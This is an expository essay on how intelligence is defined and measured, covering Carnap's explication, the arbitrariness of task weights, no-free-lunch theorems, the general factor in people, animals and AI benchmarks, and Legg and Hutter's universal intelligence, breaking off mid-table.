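# Defining and measuring intelligence: how far the yardstick is arbitrary, and where simple response ends and intelligent response begins

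## What it means to define and to measure intelligence

Intelligence is the general name for whatever makes a person, an animal or a machine good at learning, reasoning, solving problems or reaching goals. Psychologists, biologists and computer scientists all study it, but they have never agreed on a definition. By 2007, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had collected more than seventy. The choice of definition matters little when judging a chess champion, but it matters a great deal in simpler cases, such as deciding whether a seedling is intelligent because it bends toward a window as it grows and so gets more light.

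Whether a seedling that bends toward light is intelligent depends on the definition, even among people who agree on exactly how it moves. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. If reaching the light counts as a goal, the seedling has a little intelligence by this definition, but only a little, because it has few goals and copes with few environments. The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt when it has too little knowledge and too few resources, which plausibly includes plants. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, compares systems by how efficiently they acquire new skills, and a seedling acquires none unless it gets better at bending with practice. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the ability to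 produce new examples of a concept from existing ones. He counts a species' production of offspring as one expression of it, so the seedling's species qualifies whether or not the seedling bends. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, requires accurate prediction of the future and some benefit from it, and doubts that plants can predict anything unprompted.

Systematic testing of human intelligence began early in the twentieth century. Charles Spearman argued in 1904 that a general factor lay behind people's results on different tests, and Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published their work on testing in 1905. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) recounts how schools turned this research into written answers to preset questions, and how the preference for writing later influenced the way people thought about intelligent machines.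 The psychologist Edwin Boring concluded that measurable intelligence is what the tests test, at least until science could extend the definition. Nobody has yet extended it in a way that is generally accepted. When Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis asked researchers and engineers about nine definitions in 2018, Wang's ranked highest, with 56 percent agreeing or strongly agreeing.

### Ordinary use, definition and measure

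In ordinary use, people apply the word "intelligent" by shared habit, agreeing on many cases without following a rule. They call the crow in the fable intelligent because it drops pebbles into a pitcher to raise the water, but they do not call a pigeon intelligent for flying home from more than 100 kilometres away. Pothos and Widdows compare the pigeon to a person who learns to walk, who gets no credit for it because evolution has equipped nearly every member of the species to do the same. Speakers would probably treat the seedling like the pigeon, but habit gives little guidance here because they have rarely had to decide such cases.

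A definition replaces the habit with a rule, which can be too broad or too narrow. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out in *Defining "Artificial Intelligence"* (2025) that under a broad enough definition even a flywheel is intelligent, since it responds to its surroundings by storing and releasing energy as needed. A definition that is too narrow excludes the classic AI programs of the 1960s to 1980s, because they followed simple, rigid rules.

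A measure of intelligence is a rule for scoring systems, or at least ranking them, that is meant to reflect how intelligent they are. Agreeing on a definition does not settle the measure. Two people who fully accept Legg and Hutter's wording can still disagree about which environments to include and how much each should count, and their scores will then differ. A measure can also exist without a definition. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that much of AI evaluation is in this condition, relying on ad hoc metrics with no coherent theory behind them, and warns that the choice of measurement procedure affects the resulting picture of AI.

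### Carnap's explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term explication for replacing a vague everyday concept, the explicandum, with an exact one, the explicatum. He set out the method in 1950 in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability*, which later appeared in Czech as *O explikaci* (1968). Before offering a definition, people have to make clear which vague concept they mean. Saying "I mean salt in the kitchen sense, not the chemist's" only identifies the explicandum; "sodium chloride" is the explication. Carnap complained that philosophers ask what life or causality is and begin answering without first checking that the question is clear enough.

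Scholars had argued for years over the right definition of probability. Carnap concluded that they had two different concepts in mind, the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event, and that much of the disagreement vanished once people kept the two apart. Similarly, researchers who define intelligence by speed of learning need not disagree with those who define it by breadth of competence, because the two groups may have different concepts in mind.

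Carnap judged an explicatum by its similarity to ordinary use, its exactness, its fruitfulness and its simplicity. His example was "fish". In everyday speech, a fish was roughly any animal that lives in water, so whales counted as fish. Zoologists introduced a narrower concept that covers only cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and breathe through gills. Carnap called it *piscis* to distinguish it from the everyday concept. He insisted that the zoologists had not refuted the people who called whales fish. They had changed a rule of language, although discoveries about animals gave them the reason. They could have chosen an equally exact concept that included whales and seals and was closer to everyday speech. But the members of *piscis* have much more in common than animals that merely live in water, so zoologists can state more general truths about them. Carnap called this fruitfulness,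 and here it outweighed similarity to ordinary use.

Carnap did not define exactness, though according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* he was sympathetic to Arne Naess's account, in which one expression is more precise than another if it permits only some of the readings that the other permits. He gave simplicity the least weight, using it mainly to choose between concepts that do about equally well on the other tests.

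None of the four tests is whether the definition is true. Carnap thought that question made no good sense, since a vague concept has no exact boundary for a definition to match. Once zoologists have fixed what *piscis* covers, though, they have to find out what its members have in common, and if the concept is badly chosen they will have very little to report. Similarly, under the International Astronomical Union's 2006 definition, a planet has to orbit the Sun, be massive enough to be nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Astronomers chose these conditions, but they had to look to see which bodies met them. Pluto fails the last condition, so it lost its status as a planet even though nothing about it had changed.

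So definitions can be better or worse without being true or false, depending on what people want to use them for. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, notes that the everyday concept of fish suits fishmongers perfectly well. But usefulness alone is not enough, because a definition must also fit what people mean by the word. Chen imagines defining intelligence as the time a subject needs to run 100 metres. Anyone with a stopwatch could apply this definition, but it has almost nothing to do with the usual meaning of intelligence.

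Peter Strawson raised a similar objection to the whole method in 1963, arguing that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap answered that many problems exist only because ordinary language is vague, and that they disappear, or turn into clearer ones, when someone restates them exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap describes a continuing debate over this exchange. Both positions seem to have some merit in the case of the seedling. A person who asks whether it is intelligent may want to know whether it learns, whether it has a goal, or whether it has a mind at all, and an exact definition based on learning does not answer the last two questions. But an experimenter can test whether the seedling learns.

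Some concepts leave more freedom in how they are defined than others. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) contrasts two cases from computer science. Alan Turing's account of what a step-by-step mechanical procedure can compute was so convincing that it serves as a model of explication, the replacement of an informal concept with a precise one. The notion of a *feasible* procedure, one that is practical to carry out, has no replacement as convincing, and each attempt to formalize it sharpens one use of the idea at the expense of others. Intelligence looks much more like feasibility, since seventy-odd definitions of it are in circulation.

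### Temperature and the three senses of "arbitrary"

Carnap also sorted concepts by how much they let people express. A classificatory concept such as *warm* puts things into groups. A comparative concept such as *warmer* puts them in order, and a quantitative concept such as *temperature* gives them numbers. Each kind is more powerful than the one before, chiefly because it permits stronger general laws. Carnap listed IQ among the quantitative concepts, next to length and price.

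Numbers alone do not make a concept fruitful. Carnap remarked that psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity by an exact description of tests, then dropped it when they failed to find the laws they hoped would connect it to anything else. Temperature succeeded because it appears in many important laws, and people came to trust it over the sensations the concept started from. If someone enters a mildly heated room first from an overheated room and later from the cold, the room feels warmer the second time. The thermometer reads the same both times, and people now say that the feeling was mistaken. A measure of intelligence might one day correct everyday judgments in this way, but it would first have to prove as fruitful as temperature did.

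If we can't measure a property numerically, we can fall back on comparison. Carnap imagined physicists who could see mercury expand but couldn't measure by how much. They could still define *warmer*, though not temperature. However, an order based on comparison may have gaps. We may be able to compare the achievements of two scholars in the same field without knowing how to compare a physicist's with a historian's.

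Temperature also helps to separate three complaints that people run together when they call a measure arbitrary.

A measure is arbitrary in unit when a free choice affects only the size of its numbers. Ice melts at 0 degrees Celsius, 32 Fahrenheit and 273.15 kelvin; water boils at 100, 212 and 373.15. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) mentions freezing and boiling water as reference points that suit people because they are familiar; neither is a natural zero. The formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, *F* = 1.8*C* + 32, keeps temperatures in the same order. *Chiral Measurements* (2021) considers the scale β = −1/*kT*, where *T* is the temperature in kelvin and *k* is a constant of physics. This scale puts absolute zero at minus infinity and completely changes the spacing between temperatures, but it still ranks ordinary temperatures from cold to hot. The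 same paper observes that people could even have given hotter things lower numbers, which would reverse the scale without changing which things are hotter. IQ is also arbitrary in unit, because testers set the average at about 100 and could have chosen 500 without changing anyone's intelligence.

Arbitrariness in ranking is far more serious, because a free choice then decides which system comes out ahead, and the main purpose of a measure of intelligence is to show which systems have more of it. If two equally defensible thermometers disagreed about whether steam was hotter than ice, physicists would doubt that there was a single property to measure. Measures of intelligence can easily disagree in this way. Chen describes two students, one who learns fast until reaching 90 percent mastery and then slows down, and another who starts slowly but is the faster learner at that point. The first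 may well reach 90 percent sooner but 99 percent later. Chollet ties the comparison to a fixed threshold of skill, which gives a definite answer, but somebody has to choose the threshold, and with learning curves like these that choice can determine who ranks higher.

Finally, a measure is arbitrary in its boundary when people are free to choose which systems count at all. For example, physics does not fix the temperature at which *warm* begins. This does little harm, because anyone who dislikes the line can move it without changing any thermometer reading. A boundary does harm when people treat it as part of the ranking. A person who cannot communicate cannot take an IQ test, and so falls outside its boundary, but may still be more intelligent than someone who takes it and scores badly.

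If intelligence can be measured on a scale, as temperature is, we could give the seedling a low score instead of arguing about whether it counts as intelligent. This works only if seedlings and people belong on the same scale, and they may not. Their relation may be more like that between Carnap's physicist and historian.

### Six definitions under Carnap's tests

Wang adapted Carnap's criteria to definitions of intelligence. Chen later applied them to six definitions to find one that would allow a fair comparison of people with machines. Chen judges fruitfulness, one of the criteria, by whether researchers can test for the property at reasonable cost and whether the results carry over to life outside the test.

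Defining intelligence by IQ tests has been useful in research on people, but the definition fails on similarity because cats, infants and adults who cannot read the questions have no score. Average scores have also risen by 5 to 25 points per generation, and many scholars doubt that intelligence itself has grown that fast. Defining intelligence as the ability to solve complex problems is simpler, and performance on such problems correlates with IQ at about 0.43, but this definition lacks exactness. Some slime moulds can find the shortest path through a maze, so defenders of the definition exclude mazes as too simple, and must then define "complex" in a way that holds for every solver. Rewards are no easier to compare across solvers. A child who dislikes marshmallows will look unintelligent in an experiment that uses them as the reward, and nobody knows how to measure a person's inner satisfactions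 and a program's reward signal on the same scale.

Definitions of intelligence as adaptation, including Wang's and Legg and Hutter's, come closest to a consensus. Chen finds them too broad because bacteria adapt, some viruses infect several species, and tardigrades survive freezing and high pressure. In Chen's view, defining intelligence as learning efficiency also fails the similarity criterion, because children learn faster than adults and would therefore count as more intelligent. Another of Chen's objections to this definition is weaker. Chen takes it to require that all systems start with the same prior knowledge, but Chollet scores prior knowledge on the same scale as experience so that systems with different starting points can be compared.

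Prediction is the best of the six because it is simple and researchers can easily check whether a forecast came true. But by this criterion a weather-forecasting system would be intelligent, and a person who foresees rain and leaves the umbrella at home would rate as highly as one who takes it. Chen therefore adds that an intelligent system must benefit from its predictions. Chen also distinguishes reactive prediction, which a stimulus triggers, from spontaneous prediction, which needs no stimulus and which plants and fungi probably lack.

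Chen sees only one drawback in the repair, a small loss of simplicity. The repair also makes intelligence depend partly on who is judging, because observers disagree about benefits. An animal that licks its wound looks clever to someone who thinks licking heals and foolish to someone who thinks it causes infection. Chen accepts this, arguing that the everyday idea of intelligence is also partly subjective.

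Chen treats including bacteria as a flaw in a definition of intelligence, and treats the new definition's narrowness as an advantage. Since the new definition was designed partly to exclude simple organisms, its exclusion of the seedling is poor evidence that plants lack intelligence. By Carnap's standards, a broad definition can still be a good one. Zoologists went against common usage when they stopped classifying whales as fish, but the general truths they could then state made up for it. A concept of intelligence that included bacteria could be justified in the same way if enough turned out to be true of bacteria, seedlings and people alike, but Chen does not examine whether anything is true of all three.

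## Why any overall score depends on a choice of tasks

Whichever definition of intelligence people choose, they can only observe intelligence in tasks, meaning anything a system can do well or badly, from playing chess to growing toward light. The main argument that measures of intelligence are arbitrary adds three premises to this one. Systems differ in which tasks they do well. Combining their results into a single score requires giving each task a weight. And nothing in the tasks themselves determines what the weights should be. If all four premises are true, which system scores highest depends partly on the people who choose the weights.

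Different systems are good at different things. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) gives the example of Clark's nutcracker, a bird that remembers where it has stored thousands of seeds. Few people could do this, but people can learn algebra and nutcrackers can't. AI models also differ in what they do well. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compares scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, with ratings from LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Models that did better on the puzzles did not always get better ratings.

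Suppose a nutcracker scores 90 out of 100 at finding stored seeds and 20 at counting, while a child scores 40 and 60. If seed-finding has weight *w* and counting has weight 1 − *w*, the nutcracker's total is 90*w* + 20(1 − *w*) and the child's is 40*w* + 60(1 − *w*). The nutcracker is ahead whenever *w* is more than 4/9. With equal weights it wins by 55 to 50, but if seed-finding has a weight of 0.4 it loses by 48 to 52. The ranking therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of weights. If the child were better at both tasks, it would win under any weights, so the choice matters only when each system is better at something.

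Giving every test equal weight still involves a choice, because the weight each skill gets depends on how the tester divides up the tasks. If the tester splits counting into three tests and leaves seed-finding as one, counting gets three quarters of the total weight and the child wins easily. An employer can instead weight tasks by how often they come up in a job, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments in their theory. But somebody with other needs or another theory can reasonably reject those weights.

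Dhar and colleagues would rather measure generality than intelligence, and they define it as a model's average performance across an environment of tasks. That average still depends on how often each task occurs in the environment. They ask for a "diverse and representative" sample of tasks, but someone must first choose the set of tasks that the sample should represent. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that calling a system generally intelligent means nothing until someone has specified the tasks, how likely each one is, how to score them, and how much time, memory and other resources the system may use. Majumdar also proves that a system can stop counting as general after an arbitrarily small change in how likely the tasks are. However, a small change can disqualify only systems that were already close to the pass mark, because if scores run from 0 to 1, moving 1 percent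 of the weight changes an average by at most 0.01.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Perhaps the fairest weighting would count every possible problem equally. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that under this weighting no method is better than any other. They studied search problems, such as finding the lowest point in a landscape by checking the height of one place after another. The landscape has finitely many places and possible heights. A problem *f* assigns a height to every place. A search algorithm *a* is a rule for choosing the next place to check, based on the places already checked and their heights. It never checks the same place twice.

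Their theorem is that for any two algorithms *a*₁ and *a*₂,

Σ *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂),

where *d* is a particular sequence of heights, *m* is the number of places checked, and the sum runs over all possible problems *f*. In other words, any two algorithms come across a given sequence of heights on equally many problems. It follows that however we score the sequences, for example by the lowest height in each, all algorithms have the same average score. An algorithm that always heads downhill finds low ground no faster, on average, than one that always heads uphill or one that picks places at random.

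Wolpert had already proved similar theorems about learning from examples, and a tiny case of these takes only a few lines. Take the eight strings of three bits, from 000 to 111, and any rule for guessing the third bit from the first two. The strings form four pairs, and the two strings in each pair have the same first two bits. The rule therefore gives the same guess for both. Since one string ends in 0 and the other in 1, the guess is right for exactly one of them. That makes one correct guess in each of the four pairs, so every possible rule is right on four strings out of eight, which is exactly half. There are sixteen such rules. Here are two that always disagree:

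| First two bits | Possible strings | "Repeat the last bit" is right on | "Change the last bit" is right on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 000, 001 | 000 | 001 |
| 01 | 010, 011 | 011 | 010 |
| 10 | 100, 101 | 100 | 101 |
| 11 | 110, 111 | 111 | 110 |

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, work through a similar case in which someone guesses every morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 ways of guessing. Each way of guessing is right every day in one history and wrong every day in another. It makes one mistake in each of three other histories and two mistakes in each of the remaining three.

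These results depend on counting all the strings or histories equally. If 000 and 111 each have a probability of 1/4 and the other six strings have 1/12 each, repeating the last bit is right two thirds of the time and changing it one third. If 010 and 101 are the common strings instead, changing the last bit is right two thirds of the time. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the exact condition for search problems. When all the problems in a set are equally likely, all algorithms tie if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the heights among the places always produces another problem in the set. The set of all smooth landscapes does not meet this condition, because shuffling the heights of a smooth hill makes it jagged. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the sets of problems people face in practice are unlikely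 to meet it.

Nobody in this debate seems to think that the real world presents all problems equally often. Wolpert and Macready wrote that practitioners certainly do not face such an even mix, and Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes weighting all problems equally as a tool for proving results about other weightings. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption of equal weighting absurd for real situations. If all outcomes were equally likely whatever had happened before, nothing could be learned from the past about the future. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that living things and machines do often learn well, although they need a built-in preference for some patterns over others.

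Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems have something in common, which is that their data are compressible. A random string of bits has less than a 1 in 500,000 chance of being reproducible by a program at least 20 bits shorter, but ordinary data sets can be compressed a great deal. Goldblum and colleagues also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and gave them to neural networks designed for pictures. The networks learned to predict well, although the tables contained nothing like a picture. Apparently a preference for simple patterns is useful across very different subjects.

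Wolpert replies that we need to know which structure the world has, not just that it has some, before we can say which method suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the burden of proof is on Wolpert, because he used the equal weighting to argue that all learning algorithms are equivalent without justifying that weighting. They still accept the weaker conclusion that for every algorithm that learns from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well.

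The theorem is therefore no reason to think that all real systems are equally intelligent. It does mean that a measure that counted all possible problems equally would give every method the same score, so a useful measure has to give some problems more weight than others. The facts about compressible data suggest that it is sensible to favour orderly problems. But they are little help in deciding how much counting should matter compared with finding seeds, since both are orderly.

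### When abilities go together

The choice of weights would matter much less if systems that did well at one task usually did well at the others, as people do. *High-performing teams* recounts Spearman's observation that students with high marks in one school subject tended to have high marks in the rest. *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* (Procopio, Keser and colleagues, 2025) calls these positive correlations one of psychology's most consistently replicated findings.

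If we add up scores on many tests, the total depends fairly little on which tests we choose, even when the tests correlate only weakly. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they have no such connection. Suppose every test in a large collection correlates at 0.3 with every other. If one psychologist adds up people's scores on twenty of the tests and another uses twenty different ones, their totals will correlate at (20 × 0.3)/(1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 0.9. The two psychologists will rank people in much the same order, though they have no test in common. Something similar happens in practice. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites research from 2004 in which separately constructed sets of tests gave general scores that correlated above 0.95. This is good evidence that the choice of tasks matters little when we compare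 people with one another.

IQ scores are useful for the same reason. To produce them, testers first give the test to a large sample of people of the same age. They work out the average and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around the average. The average becomes an IQ of 100, and on most tests each standard deviation above or below it is worth 15 points:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − average)/(standard deviation).

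If the sample averages 40 correct answers with a standard deviation of 8, someone with 48 correct answers has an IQ of 115, which is higher than about 84 percent of people. An IQ is a position in a population, so a person with an IQ of 120 is not 20 percent more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100. If everyone improved by the same amount and the testers drew a new sample, nobody's IQ would change. Anything outside the population, such as a nutcracker, has no IQ.

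Spearman thought that the tests correlated because they all drew on one general factor, *g*, which he described as a kind of mental energy. In this model a person's score on test *j* is *a*ⱼ*g* + *s*ⱼ, where *a*ⱼ is how strongly the test depends on *g* and *s*ⱼ is an ability specific to that test. If the specific abilities are unrelated to *g* and to each other, and all scores are standardized, the correlation between tests *j* and *k* is *a*ⱼ × *a*ₖ. Statisticians can therefore estimate the factor from the correlations. Krakauer says that it usually accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in people's scores across a set of tests.

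In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations could arise without any general factor. Suppose the mind has a very large number *N* of small, independent, equally important abilities, and each test draws on a random selection of them. If one test uses a fraction *p* of the abilities and another uses a fraction *q*, they will share about *pqN* abilities. The variance of each test is proportional to the number of abilities it uses, *pN* or *qN*, so the correlation is *pqN*/√(*pN* × *qN*), which equals √*p* × √*q*. This has the same form as Spearman's *a*ⱼ × *a*ₖ. Ten tests that each use 40 percent of the abilities would all correlate at about 0.4. The apparent general factor would account for 46 percent of the variance, well within the human range, even though only about one ability in 10,000 would be used in all ten tests.

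So the correlations don't show whether *g* is a single thing in the head. Krakauer distinguishes *g* as a statistical summary, which hardly anyone doubts, from *g* as the cause of the pattern it summarizes. The pattern could arise without such a cause, for instance if abilities help each other develop, as when reading improves vocabulary and vocabulary makes reading easier. We can rank people without settling the question, because the totals agree either way, but we have to settle it before extending the ranking to animals or machines. If *g* were one power, they might have more or less of it, but if it comes from the way human abilities overlap in human tests, we have no reason to expect the same overlap in animals or machines.

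### The general factor in animals and AI models

Correlations between cognitive tasks are much weaker within animal species. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues pooled 555 of these correlations and found an average of only 0.185. Individual studies often report results that sound more impressive. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of wild birds, cites several that found a general factor accounting for 30 to 60 percent of the variance.

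Much of the difference is arithmetic. If *k* tasks all correlate at *r*, the general factor accounts for (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variance. With six tasks, that is 32 percent when the correlation is 0.185 and 17 percent when it is zero. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports 38 to 43 percent for mice on five tasks, which corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.25. It also mentions song sparrows as an exception among birds, because their results gave two factors and some tasks were unrelated to the main one.

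The animal studies are also small. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, notes that similar research typically tests fewer than 20 animals. In three earlier studies it lists, 8, 6 and 12 of the 15 correlations were below 0.25. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* raises the possibility that low correlations reflect unreliable tests rather than the lack of a general ability. A test that gives an animal a different score each day cannot correlate strongly with anything. High correlations can also mislead, because the tasks may all test the same narrow skill, such as learning which colour goes with food. The wild-bird study adds that different sets of tasks can give different estimates of *g*. The choice of tasks therefore probably matters even when we compare animals of one species.

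AI models' scores on different tests correlate more strongly than people's do. Krakauer treated 19 models as test-takers and five benchmarks, the standard tests for AI, as the tests, and one factor accounted for 90 percent of the variance in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75 percent across 156 language models and ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews a 2024 study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, in which scores on different benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.73 and a general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance.

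Newer AI models are better than older ones at nearly everything, which is enough to produce correlations between their scores, so these figures do not mean that models have more general intelligence than people. Similarly, in a school with pupils aged 5 to 18, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the general factor's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, so the date explains some of the pattern but not most of it. Scores could also correlate because models learn from much the same text and their makers work to improve results on the same well-known benchmarks. The share was lower, at 64 percent on four benchmarks, for models released from September 2024 onward, when some companies began to specialize in step-by-step reasoning. But that group contained only four models, too few to show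 that the general factor is weakening, and the data end in December 2025.

Even a very strong factor would rank only members of the population it came from. People with long arms tend to have long legs, so we could extract a general factor of limb length and use it to rank people. But it would not help us decide whether a kangaroo, with short arms and long legs, has longer limbs than an orangutan, with long arms and short legs. Similarly, a person who can multiply eight-digit numbers in their head will probably do well on other tests, but a pocket calculator will not.

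A factor also reflects only what varies within the group. Nearly everyone in a sample of healthy adults can walk across a room, so walking would contribute almost nothing to a factor computed from their scores, even though engineers have found it very hard to build machines that walk. To compare a person with a robot, we have to decide how much walking counts, and we cannot work that out from correlations among human scores.

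To defend an overall ranking of different kinds of system, we would need to find that those that do well on one task tend to do well on others. There is some evidence of this among primates. *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, a study of cotton-top tamarins, cites a meta-analysis of several genera that points to a general factor. But it warns that correlations between species may have different causes from correlations within one. Primates are also close relatives with similar bodies and brains. Nobody has shown anything comparable for a group that includes primates, chess programs and seedlings, whose abilities seem to be only weakly correlated.

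### Realists and pluralists

Oldenburg and colleagues call someone a *realist* if they believe that intelligence is one universal capacity, which scientists can discover and which different systems have to different degrees. A *pluralist* believes that intelligence takes many forms, that we can understand each only in its own setting, and that no common scale ranks them all. Few researchers fully hold either view.

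Realists think one account of intelligence can cover very different tasks, much as Newton showed that one law covers feathers and stones, though they fall differently. A desert ant finds its way home by keeping track of the distance and direction it has travelled, while an animal in a forest can use landmarks. Realists see both methods as approximate solutions to the problem of finding a good path with limited information, and think we can ask how close each comes to the best possible solution. They do not expect all systems to work alike inside. An octopus does much of its neural processing in its arms, but realists can still treat the whole animal as one system and ask how well it achieves its goals.

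A pluralist answers that the researcher has invented the common problem. The ant has its own body and its own desert, and "path planning" is a human description of what it does. This is close to the view that intelligence is in the eye of the beholder. The ant's method would fail badly in a forest, and landmarks are no use in a featureless desert, so pluralists think it makes no sense to ask which method is better in general. They also reject the comparison with physics because it assumes that intelligence has universal building blocks, which they deny. And they doubt that we can separate the octopus's intelligence from its body if its arms do part of the work.

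Each view has a problem. The realist has to say what the best solution is best *for*, and the answer changes with the environment, which brings back the question of weights. If the pluralist counts any strategy that suits its surroundings as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent, including the seedling's, and calling something intelligent tells us almost nothing about it. Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that pluralists would do better to ask about other properties, such as how efficient or how dangerous a system is. People can also combine the two positions, for example by believing that intelligence is one thing but testing abilities separately because no universal test works yet.

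In a related public dispute in December 2025, Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, called human generality an illusion and pointed out that people are bad at chess compared with computers, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize somewhat, as the no-free-lunch theorem suggests. But he argued that the human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that it was remarkable that people invented chess at all.

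LeCun and his co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) that people's limited time, memory and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They also cited the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that specialized systems will beat general ones. The theorem does not prove this, because it averages over all possible problems, and a general method can do well on the problems that occur in practice if they have enough in common. Goldblum and colleagues note that a single type of neural network now handles many tasks that used to need separate methods.

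LeCun defines intelligence as predicting the results of actions and using the predictions to plan, so he is not fully a pluralist. He and Hassabis agree on most of the facts about brains and chess but differ over which tasks should count. Hassabis includes everything a person could learn with unlimited time and memory, while LeCun includes only what people can manage within their limits and compares that with all possible problems.

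## Weighting tasks by simplicity: universal intelligence

People who disagree about which tasks matter might still agree on a formula for weighting them. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a formula that includes every task a computer could set and gives simpler tasks more weight. It formalizes each part of their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

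The agent is the system whose intelligence we want to measure, and the environment is whatever it interacts with. At each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. We define the agent by its policy, the rule for choosing its next action based on what it has sensed so far, regardless of how it works inside. Its goal is always to collect as much reward as possible. Legg and Hutter chose rewards because many animals and machines cannot understand instructions, and people train animals with rewards too.

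In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and zero and two heads each come up a quarter of the time, so always guessing one is a good policy. A player who also keeps count of the results, and changes the guess if the coins turn out to be biased, does well in more environments.

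An agent's value in an environment, *V*, is the total reward it can expect there. To compare totals, we have to decide how much early rewards count relative to late ones. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid setting a time limit by admitting only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. Some of these environments give their rewards early and favour quick agents, while others favour patient ones, so which of the two agents scores higher depends on the environments' weights.

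### Simplicity as program length

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter took their weights from Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, followed by 58.

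To make simplicity exact, they used Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long string of coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. The length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it, so someone has to choose a reference machine in advance. That machine must be universal, meaning that it can imitate any other computer when given the right program.

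An environment with complexity *K* has a weight of 2^(−*K*), so each extra bit halves the weight. This is also the chance of writing its shortest program by tossing a coin for every bit. The universal intelligence of an agent π is the sum, over all environments μ, of weight times value:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ).

The weights add up to at most 1, so no score can be higher than 1.

Υ ranks simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores low. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue is superb in one fairly complex environment but useless elsewhere, so it ranks below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off. A version of that program that stores more of the past ranks higher still. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, ranks highest. Before each action, AIXI considers every environment that could have produced its experience so far,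 gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No program can work out *K* in every case, so no computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Hutter accept that Υ can't be calculated exactly because they were offering a definition, not a practical test.

Legg and Hutter thought this definition avoided most human bias. The makers of an IQ test choose the problems and the weights, and their culture influences both choices. But all the general models of computation proposed so far can compute the same things, which suggests that computation is fundamental and not a product of any culture. A measure that covers all computable environments and weights them by program length doesn't refer to human senses or interests. Legg and Hutter even wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialized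 for information from the human senses. They admitted that a different reference machine could change which of two agents scores higher, but they expected the effect to be minor if the machines were simple and the agents highly intelligent.

### Changing the reference machine

The order of two agents can change with the choice of machine. For example, agents A and B might face three environments whose shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long on the first machine and 3, 2 and 1 bits long on the second.

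| Environment | Value for A | Value for B | Weight on first machine | Weight on second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
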